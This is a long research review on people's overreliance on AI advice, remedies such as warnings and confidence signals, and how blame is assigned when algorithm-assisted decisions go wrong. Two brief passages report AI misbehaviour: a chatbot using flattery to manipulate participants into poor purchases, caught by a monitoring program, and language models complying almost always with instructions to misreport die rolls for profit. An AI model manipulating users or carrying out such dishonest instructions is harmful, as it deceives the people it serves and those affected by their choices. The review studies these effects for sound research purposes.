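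The planted errors may also have made the light look more reliable than it would be in practice. Three other models have a good chance of recognising a mistake that researchers insert into ChatGPT's answer. But a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself may come from a gap in medical texts that all the models learned from, and the other three could then confidently agree with it. The trial had no group that saw only the accuracy reminder or only the light, so it can't show which part worked. Physicians may also have done better partly because the light gave them extra advice from three more AI systems.

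### Warnings

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested such a notice on 186 medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses in each of three cases, then read an argument for the other diagnosis that supposedly came from ChatGPT. They switched diagnoses 15.9 per cent of the time with the notice and 15.3 per cent without it.

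The title claims more than the trial can support. Kıyak and colleagues wrote the cases so that both diagnoses were plausible, so switching was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. The students were already reluctant to follow ChatGPT, which left little overreliance for a warning to reduce. The estimate is also so imprecise that the warning could have halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them.

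In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured both overreliance and underreliance. They asked 400 people to answer two hard questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. One group saw the plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third group saw the advice with coloured highlights on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. The fourth group saw the reasoning but had to work out the recommended answer.

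The table compares the results for the law questions with the two remedies described earlier.

| Remedy | Effect with wrong advice | Effect with right advice | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing interfaces (meals) | Followed 48%, down from 64% | About 67% answered correctly, down from about 72% | 30 seconds a meal for the waiting version |
| Accuracy reminder and coloured light (medical cases) | Scores up 7.6 points over all cases | Included in that average | Reading one signal per case |
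| Reminder to verify (law questions) | Followed 44%, down from 56% | Followed 71%, up from 66% | Little |
| Highlighted words (law questions) | Followed 38%, down from 56% | Followed 52%, down from 66% | Moderate |
| Recommended answer left out (law questions) | Followed 37%, down from 56% | Followed 58%, down from 66% | Largest |

The simple reminder did best, because people followed less wrong advice without following less of the right advice. Highlighting and leaving out the answer reduced both. (None of the changes with right advice on the law questions was statistically significant, so the true costs could be larger or smaller.)

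The researchers arranged for GPT-4o's advice to be wrong half the time in this experiment. If it were right in three out of four disagreements, highlighting would lead people to reject about 4 or 5 more wrong recommendations per hundred disagreements, but also about 10 more right ones. Rejecting a wrong recommendation doesn't always produce a correct answer, since only 36 per cent of participants' first answers to the law questions were right.

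The reminder's advantage also disappeared in the other task, where no remedy made people reliably better at telling good estimates from bad. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on chatbots' false statements, concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies it covers. In one study it describes, a countermeasure made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by the falsehoods they read.

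A warning may work better if it appears when something looks wrong. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), a second program monitored a chatbot that used tactics such as flattery to steer 150 participants towards poor choices, such as an overpriced hotel. Warnings during the conversation reduced the share of these recommendations that people followed from 71.7 to 53.7 per cent. Also making people write a response to the warning had no detectable added benefit, though with only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small one. The experiment tested manipulation rather than honest errors, and it doesn't show whether false alarms would put people off good recommendations.

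### Confidence that means something

A traffic light or percentage that shows a system's confidence can help people judge when to be careful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that the confidence shown matches how often the system is right. For example, about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence should be correct.

A system's stated confidence can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide which answers to check. This happens if the system is right in 85 cases out of 100 and states 85 per cent confidence every time. Another calibrated system with the same accuracy might state 95 per cent confidence in 60 cases, of which 57 are right, and 70 per cent in the other 40, of which 28 are right. A person who checks only the 40 lower-confidence answers will look at 12 of the 15 errors.

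People also have to use the information. In the meal experiment, people who were shown the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain did no better than people who saw only the explanation. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the highlighting reflected the probability the model had assigned to each word, not whether its conclusion was true. Participants didn't know how the highlights worked, and they rated this advice as less accurate and less helpful than the plain version.

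An average accuracy figure goes out of date when the system or its cases change. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment were told accurately how the AI had performed in testing, but that description no longer matched the advice they received. The reminder in Qazi and colleagues' nudge could mislead in the same way if a hospital keeps displaying last year's figure, or if its patients are unlike the cases in the standard tests.

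### Learning where a system fails

General training in AI doesn't seem to be enough, since the physicians whom ChatGPT misled in the 2025 trial had all taken an AI course. Qazi and colleagues required at least 10 hours of training from everyone in the nudge trial, and the nudge still improved scores.

More specific information looks more promising. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reports a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which people read descriptions of where an AI tended to fail. In three kinds of task, these people became better at finding the AI's errors and at deciding when to rely on it.

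Knowing where a system tends to err can also save time. Suppose a system makes 15 errors in 100 cases, 10 of them among the 20 patients under five years old. A doctor who knows this can check those 20 cases and catch up to two-thirds of the errors. A doctor who knows only that the system is sometimes wrong would have to check about 67 random cases to find as many.

Training could also include real examples of a system's errors, but that might lead people to stop using the system altogether, as some participants did in the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion. Trainees would probably also need to see cases the system handles well, and to practise telling the two kinds of case apart.

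### When the system declines to answer

If a system gives no advice when it is uncertain, nobody can follow its mistakes in those cases. Take the system that is 70 per cent confident in 40 of its hundred answers. If it withholds those 40, it removes 12 wrong recommendations and 28 right ones. A person who would get 30 of those cases right by herself does better than if she had copied the system's answers, but one who would get 24 right does worse. Cases that are hard for the system are often hard for people too, so the second outcome is quite possible. Either way, she has to do all the work in those 40 cases herself.

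There is little direct evidence on this remedy. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* mentions research in which explicit statements that an AI had no data on a question changed how people used its answers, but says that a company's chatbot probably wouldn't make such statements on its own. A system that withholds advice should state that it can't judge the case, because people may take the lack of advice as a good sign, as the readers of unmarked mammograms apparently did.

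### After a thousand cases

All these experiments were short. A physician who sees a red light for the first time, in a trial she knows researchers will score, will probably take it seriously, but she may treat it differently after a year.

Suppose a light turns red for 80 per cent of wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of right ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, as in the nudge trial, 40 out of every 45 red lights mark errors. If a user has the same light for a thousand routine cases in which the AI is wrong 30 times, she sees 121 red lights, of which 24 mark errors and 97 are false alarms.

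She will soon learn that four out of five red lights appear on cases with no error. If each check takes five minutes, she will spend about ten hours on the 121 checks and find at most 24 errors, or one every 25 minutes. That may be a good use of her time if the errors are missed cancers, but on a busy ward she will be tempted to skip some checks. She may also look less closely at the cases without a red light, which contain the other six errors.

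Bo and colleagues expect fixed disclaimers to lose their effect in a similar way, because people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. They suggest varying the wording, or showing the warning only when errors are especially likely. Forcing people to wait or to enter their own answer before they see the advice can also become less effective, because they can read their email during the wait or type anything to make the advice appear. A 30-second wait also adds more than eight hours to a thousand cases.

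To find out whether a remedy lasts, researchers would have to follow two groups for months, one with the remedy and one without, while the AI made errors at its ordinary rate. They would need to measure how often each group accepted right and wrong recommendations in the first month and in the sixth, how long each case took, and how many warnings people investigated. They would also have to keep testing whether the confidence signal was calibrated.

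Such a trial would be large. Each of the 72 physicians in the nudge trial faced three wrong recommendations. If the AI were wrong in 3 per cent of cases, each physician would have to see a hundred cases to face that many, and someone would have to establish the correct diagnosis in every case. Researchers could include some past cases with known diagnoses to observe how physicians respond to real AI errors without putting current patients at risk.

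They should also test the physicians without AI at the beginning and the end. Schlicker and colleagues point out that making one's own diagnosis first takes longer but may preserve diagnostic skill. Any such benefit would build up over months, so an afternoon-long experiment would miss it.

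## Whom do people hold responsible when a decision made with an algorithm goes wrong?

No remedy for overreliance catches every mistake, and someone is usually held responsible for the rest. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, describe a lawyer who submitted documents containing false information in October 2024 after relying on AI tools. A judge recommended a $15,000 fine, though other lawyers have been fined as little as $1,000 in similar cases.

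How responsible a lawyer feels for a decision made with an algorithm can differ from how responsible other people think he is. If he doesn't feel responsible, he may take less care over the next decision. He can lose money, clients or his career if other people hold him responsible, and if he can predict their judgements, they may also influence whether he follows an algorithm's advice.

### One available action or six

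In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how responsible people feel when an AI limits their choices. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone in ten short flights. On each flight the drone got into difficulty, for example because of bad weather, and the screen showed six possible actions. Participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. One group could choose any of the six. For the other groups, an AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, which left four, two or one.

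In the first nine flights, the AI always left the correct action available. In the tenth, the researchers made every action end in a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

People with only one available action felt less responsible than each of the other groups. They also saw a weaker link between their action and the crash, and felt they knew less about it. But people with two actions to choose from felt about as responsible as people with six.

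Nobody could have prevented the last crash, so people who could choose among two, four or six actions had no more control over the result than people with only one. They still felt more responsible. That was reasonable, because they didn't know the choice made no difference, but the feeling apparently depended on whether they seemed to have a choice rather than on whether it could change the result.

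Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by giving overseers "pseudo-choices", options that can't improve the outcome. Participants in the experiment who had only one available action already had such a choice. They could reject the action, but this wouldn't have saved the drone, and they did so in only 22 of 700 decisions.

The people who had only one action available also made better decisions in the first nine flights, because the AI had in effect chosen for them. Reducing the options from six to four or two did not detectably improve decisions. In this experiment, the restrictions made the drone safer only when they also weakened the overseer's sense of responsibility.

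It is less clear whether participants passed the responsibility on to the AI. Faas and colleagues report in their abstract that judgements of the AI's responsibility did not differ between the groups, but in their results they report a statistically significant difference between people with one action and people with six. They do not state which group held the AI more responsible. Judgements of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly.

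The participants were also novices watching videos, and no real drone could crash. The main question was only whether they were "responsible". A participant could agree because her choice came just before the crash, without thinking she deserved any blame.

### A computer as a partner

A person who makes a decision with an AI might feel less responsible for it, even if she is free to choose, because she is no longer deciding alone. Deciding with other people has this effect, so the useful comparison is between sharing a decision with a machine and sharing it with a person.

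In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) compared sharing a decision with a person to sharing it with a computer. They ran a game with 399 people, mostly students, at the University of Jena. In the simplest version, one player chose between taking €12 and leaving a stranger €2, or giving each of them €10. In the second version, two players decided, and the selfish division went ahead only if both chose it. In the third, a computer chose for the second player. Everyone knew that the computer picked the selfish option as often as people had in earlier games.

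Players then rated their responsibility for the outcome from 0 to 100. Those who decided alone gave ratings 14 points higher than those who shared the decision with a person. Ratings were similar when players shared the decision with a computer, averaging 2.4 points lower than with a person (95 per cent confidence interval from 8.9 points lower to 4.2 points higher). Feelings of guilt and the number of selfish choices did not differ significantly between any of the versions.

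The computer therefore seems to have offered some moral cover, but no more than another person would have. (At a conference a year earlier, Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) had reported a strong effect of the treatments on perceived responsibility. The journal version, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), again reports none.)

This was a very simple machine that gave no advice and behaved like the average player. A system whose reasoning nobody can follow might give people a better excuse. But Leib and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment that did involve advice from a language model, and its participants also felt they shared responsibility to the same extent whether an AI or a human had advised them.

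### Asking for profit without asking for a lie

A person who hands over a whole task can avoid spelling out what she wants done. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes cheating easier. Participants privately saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a 2 as a 6 earned four extra cents. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine to do it.

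| How participants made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose the example data that trained the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues found almost the same pattern in a second study, in which people could decide whether to delegate. They suggest that people are reluctant to cheat because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest, and that giving vague instructions reduces this reluctance. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can get the machine to misreport without spelling out the lie, as they would have to if they wrote a rule that turns every 2 into a 6.

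This explanation fits the results, but the studies measured cheating, not how responsible people felt. Also, only one of the dial's seven positions asked for accuracy alone, and some people who picked a middle setting may not have thought of it as cheating. That can't account for the whole effect, because according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of participants who only set a goal cheated as much as they could.

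The vagueness of the instructions may matter more than whether a machine or a person receives them. In a further study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for a human agent and some for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked the machine to cheat more often. Nobody in these experiments could set a dial for a human agent, and if they could have, they might have asked human agents for profit as readily as they asked machines.

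The study tested four language models, all since replaced by newer ones. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, three of the models complied 98 per cent of the time and the fourth 79 per cent. Many of the human agents refused, although they would have earned more by complying. An employee who receives a dishonest order may object and so remind her boss what he is asking for, but the models seldom objected.

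People may also want to avoid a difficult choice without wanting to cheat. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave participants a real donation decision that they could make themselves or delegate. Across two experiments with 5,639 people, participants delegated significantly more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was another person.

In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of experiments in economics, Irlenbusch (2026) sees this as evidence that people's usual dislike of algorithms in moral matters can reverse when an algorithm lets them offload responsibility. But in an older experiment by Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, described by Kirchkamp and Strobel, only 27 per cent of people delegating a decision that affected someone else chose a computer over a person, although the computer copied human behaviour exactly. Those participants could choose between the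 two, whereas someone who can delegate only to an AI may do so to avoid deciding, even if she would have preferred a person.

### A mistake at the bank

People who delegate decisions to avoid responsibility hope both to feel less responsible and to be blamed less by others. Observers may not accept that a machine was to blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 people read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. The team was either an employee and an AI system or two employees. In the scenario, an internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake but didn't establish which member had caused it.

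Participants divided the responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how much they gave the employee. In some cases they imagined being this employee, and in others they judged somebody else.

| Mistake | Who the employee was | Partner was an AI | Partner was a person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (study 1) | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
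| Falsified financial information (study 2) | Someone else | 65.6 | 51.4 | 14.2 |
| Wrong file numbers (study 2) | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| Loans that clients couldn't repay (study 3) | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| Discrimination (study 4) | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| Discrimination (study 4) | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

(For the falsified information, Nyilasy and colleagues give 65.6 in a table and 64.6 in the text. With the lower figure, the difference would be 13.2.)

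In every comparison, participants assigned more responsibility to the employee when the partner was an AI. They did so even when they were judging themselves and could easily have blamed the machine. The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference.

However, participants still gave the AI between about a third and a half of the responsibility, and in the first study slightly more than they gave themselves. They would have given a human colleague a larger share. An employee who works with an AI may therefore be less protected from blame than one who works with a colleague, even if most people agree that the AI was partly at fault.

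Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to autonomy. On their account, people see an AI as working within limits that others have set, while the employee could have questioned its output or overruled it. In the second study, participants rated the employee as having acted more independently than the partner, and the difference was much larger when the partner was an AI.

In that study, working with an AI raised the employee's responsibility by 12 points, and differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of them, a result known as mediation. The evidence that autonomy caused this part of the effect is indirect, because participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility. Someone who had just blamed the employee may have described her as more independent to justify the choice.

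The researchers also tested two other explanations. Participants who saw the AI as having less of a mind, for example because it couldn't tell right from wrong, did not assign significantly more responsibility to the human. Nor did people take more responsibility because the AI threatened their self-worth.

All four studies used imagined cases at a bank, and the researchers did not preregister them (publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses in advance). The consistency of the results makes chance a less likely explanation, but people might react differently to a real mistake that cost them money.

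The teams in these scenarios also differ from a person with an adviser, because nobody knew who had done what. When a doctor signs a diagnosis after receiving an AI's recommendation, everyone knows who made the final decision. This could increase the doctor's share of the blame and make it matter less whether the adviser was a machine.

### Paying to punish

Leib and colleagues tested a case in which the final decision was clear. They first had 60 people choose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some received advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, to make the selfish or the generous choice. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these decisions. The judges knew whether a person or GPT-4 had written the advice and which option it recommended, but did not read it.

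The judges could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish a decision-maker, who lost three points for each point spent. At the end, the points were worth real money for some of the judges and the people they had punished. The table shows how many points the judges spent on average.

| Advice the decision-maker received | After a selfish choice | After a generous choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.41 | 1.92 |
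| Selfish, from a person | 4.35 | 2.24 |
| Selfish, from an AI | 4.33 | 2.21 |
| Generous, from a person | 6.21 | 1.71 |
| Generous, from an AI | 6.03 | 1.74 |

(The text of the article gives 1.17 instead of 1.71, but the other figures in the article are consistent only with 1.71.)

Judges spent about one point less on punishing people who acted selfishly after receiving selfish advice than on punishing people who acted selfishly without advice. Punishment was nearly the same whether the advice came from a person or an AI. The two averages differ by 0.02 points, and the confidence interval rules out a difference of more than about a third of a point in either direction.

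The judges also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser. When someone had followed selfish advice, they assigned 37.8 out of 100 to a human adviser and 35.7 to an AI, and the difference was similar for generous advice. As in the bank studies, people assigned slightly less responsibility to a machine than to a person, but here the difference was only about two points. Leib and colleagues describe this comparison as exploratory.

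This small difference in responsibility did not lead to a difference in punishment. Leib and colleagues suggest that the difference in responsibility may have been too small for people to spend money on, or that the judges concentrated on the decision-maker because they couldn't punish the adviser. Each judge also assessed all ten combinations of advice and choice, and someone who sees the human and AI versions close together may deliberately treat them alike.

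The experiment is better evidence about excuses for selfishness than about overreliance. A person who keeps the charity's money because a chatbot suggested it knows the choice is selfish. People may judge that quite differently from the honest mistake of a doctor who believes an algorithm's wrong diagnosis.

Handing over the decision entirely may provide more cover than taking advice. Irlenbusch describes a 2022 experiment by Till Feier and colleagues in which people who delegated a task received milder punishment after a bad result if the delegate was a machine. Delegating to a person brought no comparable reduction. But in Gogoll and Uhl's experiment, observers gave more reward to people who delegated to a human than to people who delegated to a computer, whatever the result. It is possible that people disapprove of handing a decision to a machine and still see its failure as partly an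 accident. (Irlenbusch used Google's NotebookLM, an AI tool, to find and summarise literature, so his brief descriptions are weaker evidence than the studies themselves.)

### When following the advice is safer

A doctor who expects others to judge her mistakes has a reason to consider which ones they will judge most harshly. Suppose she disagrees with an AI's recommendation, and either she or the AI is right.

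| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She follows it | The patient gets the right treatment | The patient comes to harm, and the AI made the same mistake |
| She overrides it | The patient comes to harm, and the records show that the AI was right | The patient gets the right treatment |

People are likely to question a doctor's decision only when a patient comes to harm. If the doctor correctly overrides an AI's recommendation, the patient recovers and the doctor may get no credit. Her risk of blame therefore depends on how harshly people judge her for overriding a correct recommendation compared with following a wrong one.

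Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 patients, the AI is right about 40 of them and the doctor about 60, and she knows these odds. Overriding the AI every time would harm 40 patients, and following it every time would harm 60. But if she is penalized 3 points for overriding a correct recommendation and 1 point for following a wrong one, her total penalty is 120 points for always overriding and 60 for always following. Following the AI would therefore halve her penalty but harm 20 more patients.

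More generally, someone who only wants to avoid penalties will follow the advice when

chance that it is right × penalty for overriding right advice > chance that it is wrong × penalty for following wrong advice

If the penalty for wrongly following advice equals the penalty for wrongly overriding it, she follows advice that is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. This is also best for the patients if both mistakes do the same harm. If the penalty for wrongly overriding it is three times as large, she follows any advice that is more than 25 per cent likely to be right, including advice she believes is probably wrong.

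This overreliance differs from the kind in most of the earlier experiments because the doctor hasn't misjudged the AI. A warning or a better explanation therefore wouldn't necessarily help. A confidence score could even make the overreliance worse if she expected others to use the score to blame her later.

Fear of blame may have influenced the bail judges in Kentucky in the same way. Leib and colleagues found some experimental evidence that people are punished for defying advice. People who made the generous choice against selfish advice received more punishment than people who made the same choice without advice. The difference was only about 0.3 points, which cost the decision-maker about four pence, and it was the same whether the advice came from a human or an AI.

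The penalty for ignoring advice was larger after selfish choices. Judges spent 1.8 points more on punishing selfish people who had ignored generous advice than on punishing those who had followed selfish advice. But ignoring a reminder to be generous may make selfishness look more deliberate, so this doesn't show that people object to ignoring advice in itself. The advice also wasn't factually right or wrong, whereas in the doctor's case it matters whether the advice was correct.

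Researchers have also presented medical cases to mock jurors, who judge invented lawsuits. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) studied how they judge physicians who accept or reject AI advice, and Bernstein and colleagues (2025) studied how they judge radiologists who miss something an AI flagged. Ordinary people's reactions to such cases can matter in court because decisions about who caused a harm often rest on common sense, as *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes.

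To test whether jurors' reactions would encourage a radiologist to defer to AI, researchers can compare how jurors judge the same mistake in different circumstances. Suppose she misses a cancer. Some jurors could learn that she worked without AI, some that the AI missed the cancer too, and some that the AI flagged it. Compared with jurors who learn she had no AI, those who learn the AI flagged the cancer may blame her more, which would give her a reason to avoid disagreeing with it. Jurors who learn the AI also missed the cancer may blame her less, in which case agreeing with the AI protects her from blame.

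Jurors would also have to judge a radiologist who follows a false alarm and sends a healthy patient for an unnecessary operation. If they blame her as much as they would for missing a flagged cancer, she has no general reason to defer to the AI. If they blame her much less, her safest policy is to act on nearly everything the AI flags, and her patients will have more unnecessary procedures. Either way, she will change her behaviour only if she has some idea of how jurors would react.

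The incentive can also work in the opposite direction. Irlenbusch describes a 2022 study by Ryan Allen and Prithwiraj Choudhury in which experienced workers were more averse to an algorithm because they felt more accountable for the consequences of accepting bad advice. For example, if a worker were penalised twice as heavily for following a wrong recommendation as for overriding a right one, she could protect herself by rejecting any advice less than about 67 per cent likely to be right. She would seem to distrust algorithms, but she might only be worried about having to justify following one.

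An organisation can influence these penalties by choosing which decisions to review. If a hospital reviewed only the cases in which doctors overrode the AI, it would find every harmful override but none of the harm from following wrong advice. Its doctors would soon learn that a mistaken override was more likely to get them into trouble than following wrong advice. If the hospital also reviewed a sample of the cases in which doctors followed the AI, it would find some of those mistakes too, and doctors could no longer count on avoiding review by deferring to the AI.

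## Is it fair to blame someone for missing a machine's mistake?

The experiments in the last section show whom people blame, but people can blame someone who doesn't deserve it. Fair blame depends on the two conditions from the first section, control and knowledge, and ignorance doesn't excuse someone who should have known better. Both conditions are hard to apply to someone who accepted a wrong recommendation. She made the final decision herself, but did so because she thought the recommendation was right.

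Suppose a doctor in a walk-in clinic has two minutes for each patient. Software recommends sending each patient home or to hospital, but gives no reasons that the doctor could check. It is right 97 times in 100, while doctors working alone at that speed would be right 85 times. The clinic can scan only a few patients a day, so the doctor needs a reason to ask for a scan. A 26-year-old woman comes in with a sore calf. The software recommends sending her home, and the doctor agrees after a quick examination finds nothing to suggest otherwise. The woman has a blood clot, which reaches her lungs and nearly kills her.

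The doctor had some control, since she could have rejected the recommendation. But she couldn't tell that it was one of the three in a hundred that were wrong, and rejecting recommendations at random would have harmed far more patients than it helped. She knew the software sometimes made mistakes, but had no reason to think it had made one here. In Fok and Weld's terms, she followed a sensible strategy that had a bad outcome. She may owe the patient an explanation and an apology, but on these facts she doesn't deserve blame.

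### One fact at a time

Small changes to the case can reverse that verdict. Each row of the table changes one fact and leaves the others as they were.

| What changes | What the doctor could have done | What she knew or should have known | Does she deserve blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has 20 minutes | Examine the leg properly | Nothing more at the start | Some, unless another patient needed the time |
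| The patient mentions an earlier clot | Ask for a scan | This patient was at unusual risk | Yes |
| A notice to staff warns that the software often misses clots in people under 30 | Ask for a scan, if one was available | This recommendation was less reliable than most | Yes, if she read the notice and could act on it |
| She has taken a course on AI | Nothing more, unless the course taught her to spot this kind of error | Software makes mistakes, which she knew already | Probably not |

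The second row seems the clearest, but people who rely on a machine can overlook what is in front of them, as even very experienced radiologists did in the mammography experiment. If most competent doctors would have missed the same sign, it may have been too much to expect this doctor to catch it. But a whole profession can be careless. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that courts have become less willing to let doctors' professional opinion alone decide what counts as negligent.

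Taking a course makes it fairer to blame a doctor only if the course gives them an ability they can use in two minutes. The physicians whom ChatGPT misled in the 2025 trial had all taken a course, so a hospital can't assume that a doctor who has taken one has no excuse.

### Machines that nobody fully controls

If the doctor isn't to blame, the people who made the software may be, but Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that when a machine learns, there may be nobody to blame. Normally, he writes, a manufacturer passes control to the user by specifying how the product behaves. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because users can't be expected to plan for that.

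A machine that keeps learning after its sale doesn't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas can't close.

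Matthias's example closest to the clinic is a system that looks for lung cancer in microscope images. He dismisses the idea that an expert should verify each diagnosis, because the system is meant for places where no expert is available. In the clinic, a doctor approves every recommendation, so there is somebody to blame, but approving a recommendation in two minutes doesn't give her the kind of control that he thinks fair blame requires.

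He concludes too quickly that if no one could predict a particular mistake, no one is responsible for it. In a footnote, he accepts that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, but calls this "a different point". In another, he writes that knowing how often a machine performs well doesn't help, because it doesn't guarantee against errors. But someone who sells a product that will fail three times in a hundred can plan for those failures without knowing when they will happen.

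The problem can also arise when a system doesn't learn. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that large bureaucracies also produce harms for which no individual seems to blame, because so many people contribute a little. Virginia's risk score for offenders didn't involve learning, but a judge still couldn't tell from the score alone whether it was wrong about the person in front of her.

### The nearest human

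In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) worries more that the wrong person will take the blame than that nobody will. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The nose then rose so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors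 froze.

French investigators listed several causes, including the pilots' training and the feedback they got from the plane, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots' failure to understand what was happening. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane. Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover still goes wrong, it counts as the pilot's failure alone.

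The pilots weren't following a wrong recommendation, so this isn't overreliance in the sense used in most of the experiments. Like the doctor, they had authority over the machine but were in a poor position to exercise it. Elish accepts that they had enough information to react and doesn't claim they were blameless.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public.

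### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Video showed the driver looking down just before the crash, and police later said she had been streaming a television show. Within days of the crash, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault.

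Federal investigators then found that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car was a modified Volvo whose own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to Elish, the Volvo's system would probably have stopped the car in time.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They charged the safety driver with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, writing in 2021, describe her as having already been found negligent and liable, but at that point prosecutors had only charged her.)

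If the police were right about the television show, she deserves some blame. Watching the road was her job, and she could have done it. Unlike the doctor, she didn't have to choose between checking the machine and attending to someone else. But others may be to blame too. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that Uber chose to test features on a public road before they were safe, and that Arizona allowed this because it wanted to attract technology companies.

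Uber also gave her a task people are known to do badly. Elish cites decades of research showing that people become less alert as automation takes over more of their work, and that they struggle when they suddenly have to take control. So the driver may have deserved her conviction and still have been a moral crumple zone, if people stopped asking about Uber's decisions once they had somebody to blame.

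### Oversight on paper

Green (2021) sees the same danger in government rules that require a person to oversee an algorithm. He examined 41 such policies and found that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask, and that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable because a human is supposedly checking them. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can then shift the blame to front-line staff. One of his examples is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after facial recognition software matched the wrong man.

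Lack of time is part of the problem. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green has said that the people overseeing systems such as Gmail's spam protection have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule. People in the fact-checking experiment followed far more of the AI's right verdicts than of its wrong ones, and a few of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city improved on the algorithm. But his proposal doesn't depend on the general claim. He wants a public agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, before adopting one. The public would then review and approve the agency's case.

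A clinic that followed this rule would have to test how many of the software's mistakes its doctors catch in two minutes. If they caught almost none, their approval would be a formality, and the clinic would know this before anyone was harmed.

### Is there a gap at all?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias's gap is really four separate problems. In the clinic, they would look like this:

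- *Culpability*: nobody deserves blame for the missed clot, because nobody had enough knowledge and control to prevent it.
- *Moral accountability*: the doctor can't explain to the patient why she was sent home.
- *Public accountability*: if the clinic is public, citizens can't find out how it makes its decisions, perhaps because a private company runs the software.
- *Active responsibility*: the people who design, buy and use the software don't see it as their job to prevent such harm, or lack the skill or motivation to do so.

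A remedy for one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. A compensation fund could pay the patient without finding anyone at fault, but she still wouldn't know why the doctor sent her home, and the clinic might change nothing. A full account of the software's reasoning that took an hour to read might help the doctor explain the mistake afterwards, but it wouldn't have helped her prevent it. To address culpability, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want at least one person involved in designing or using a system to understand its limits and to know that others may rightly hold her responsible for what it does.

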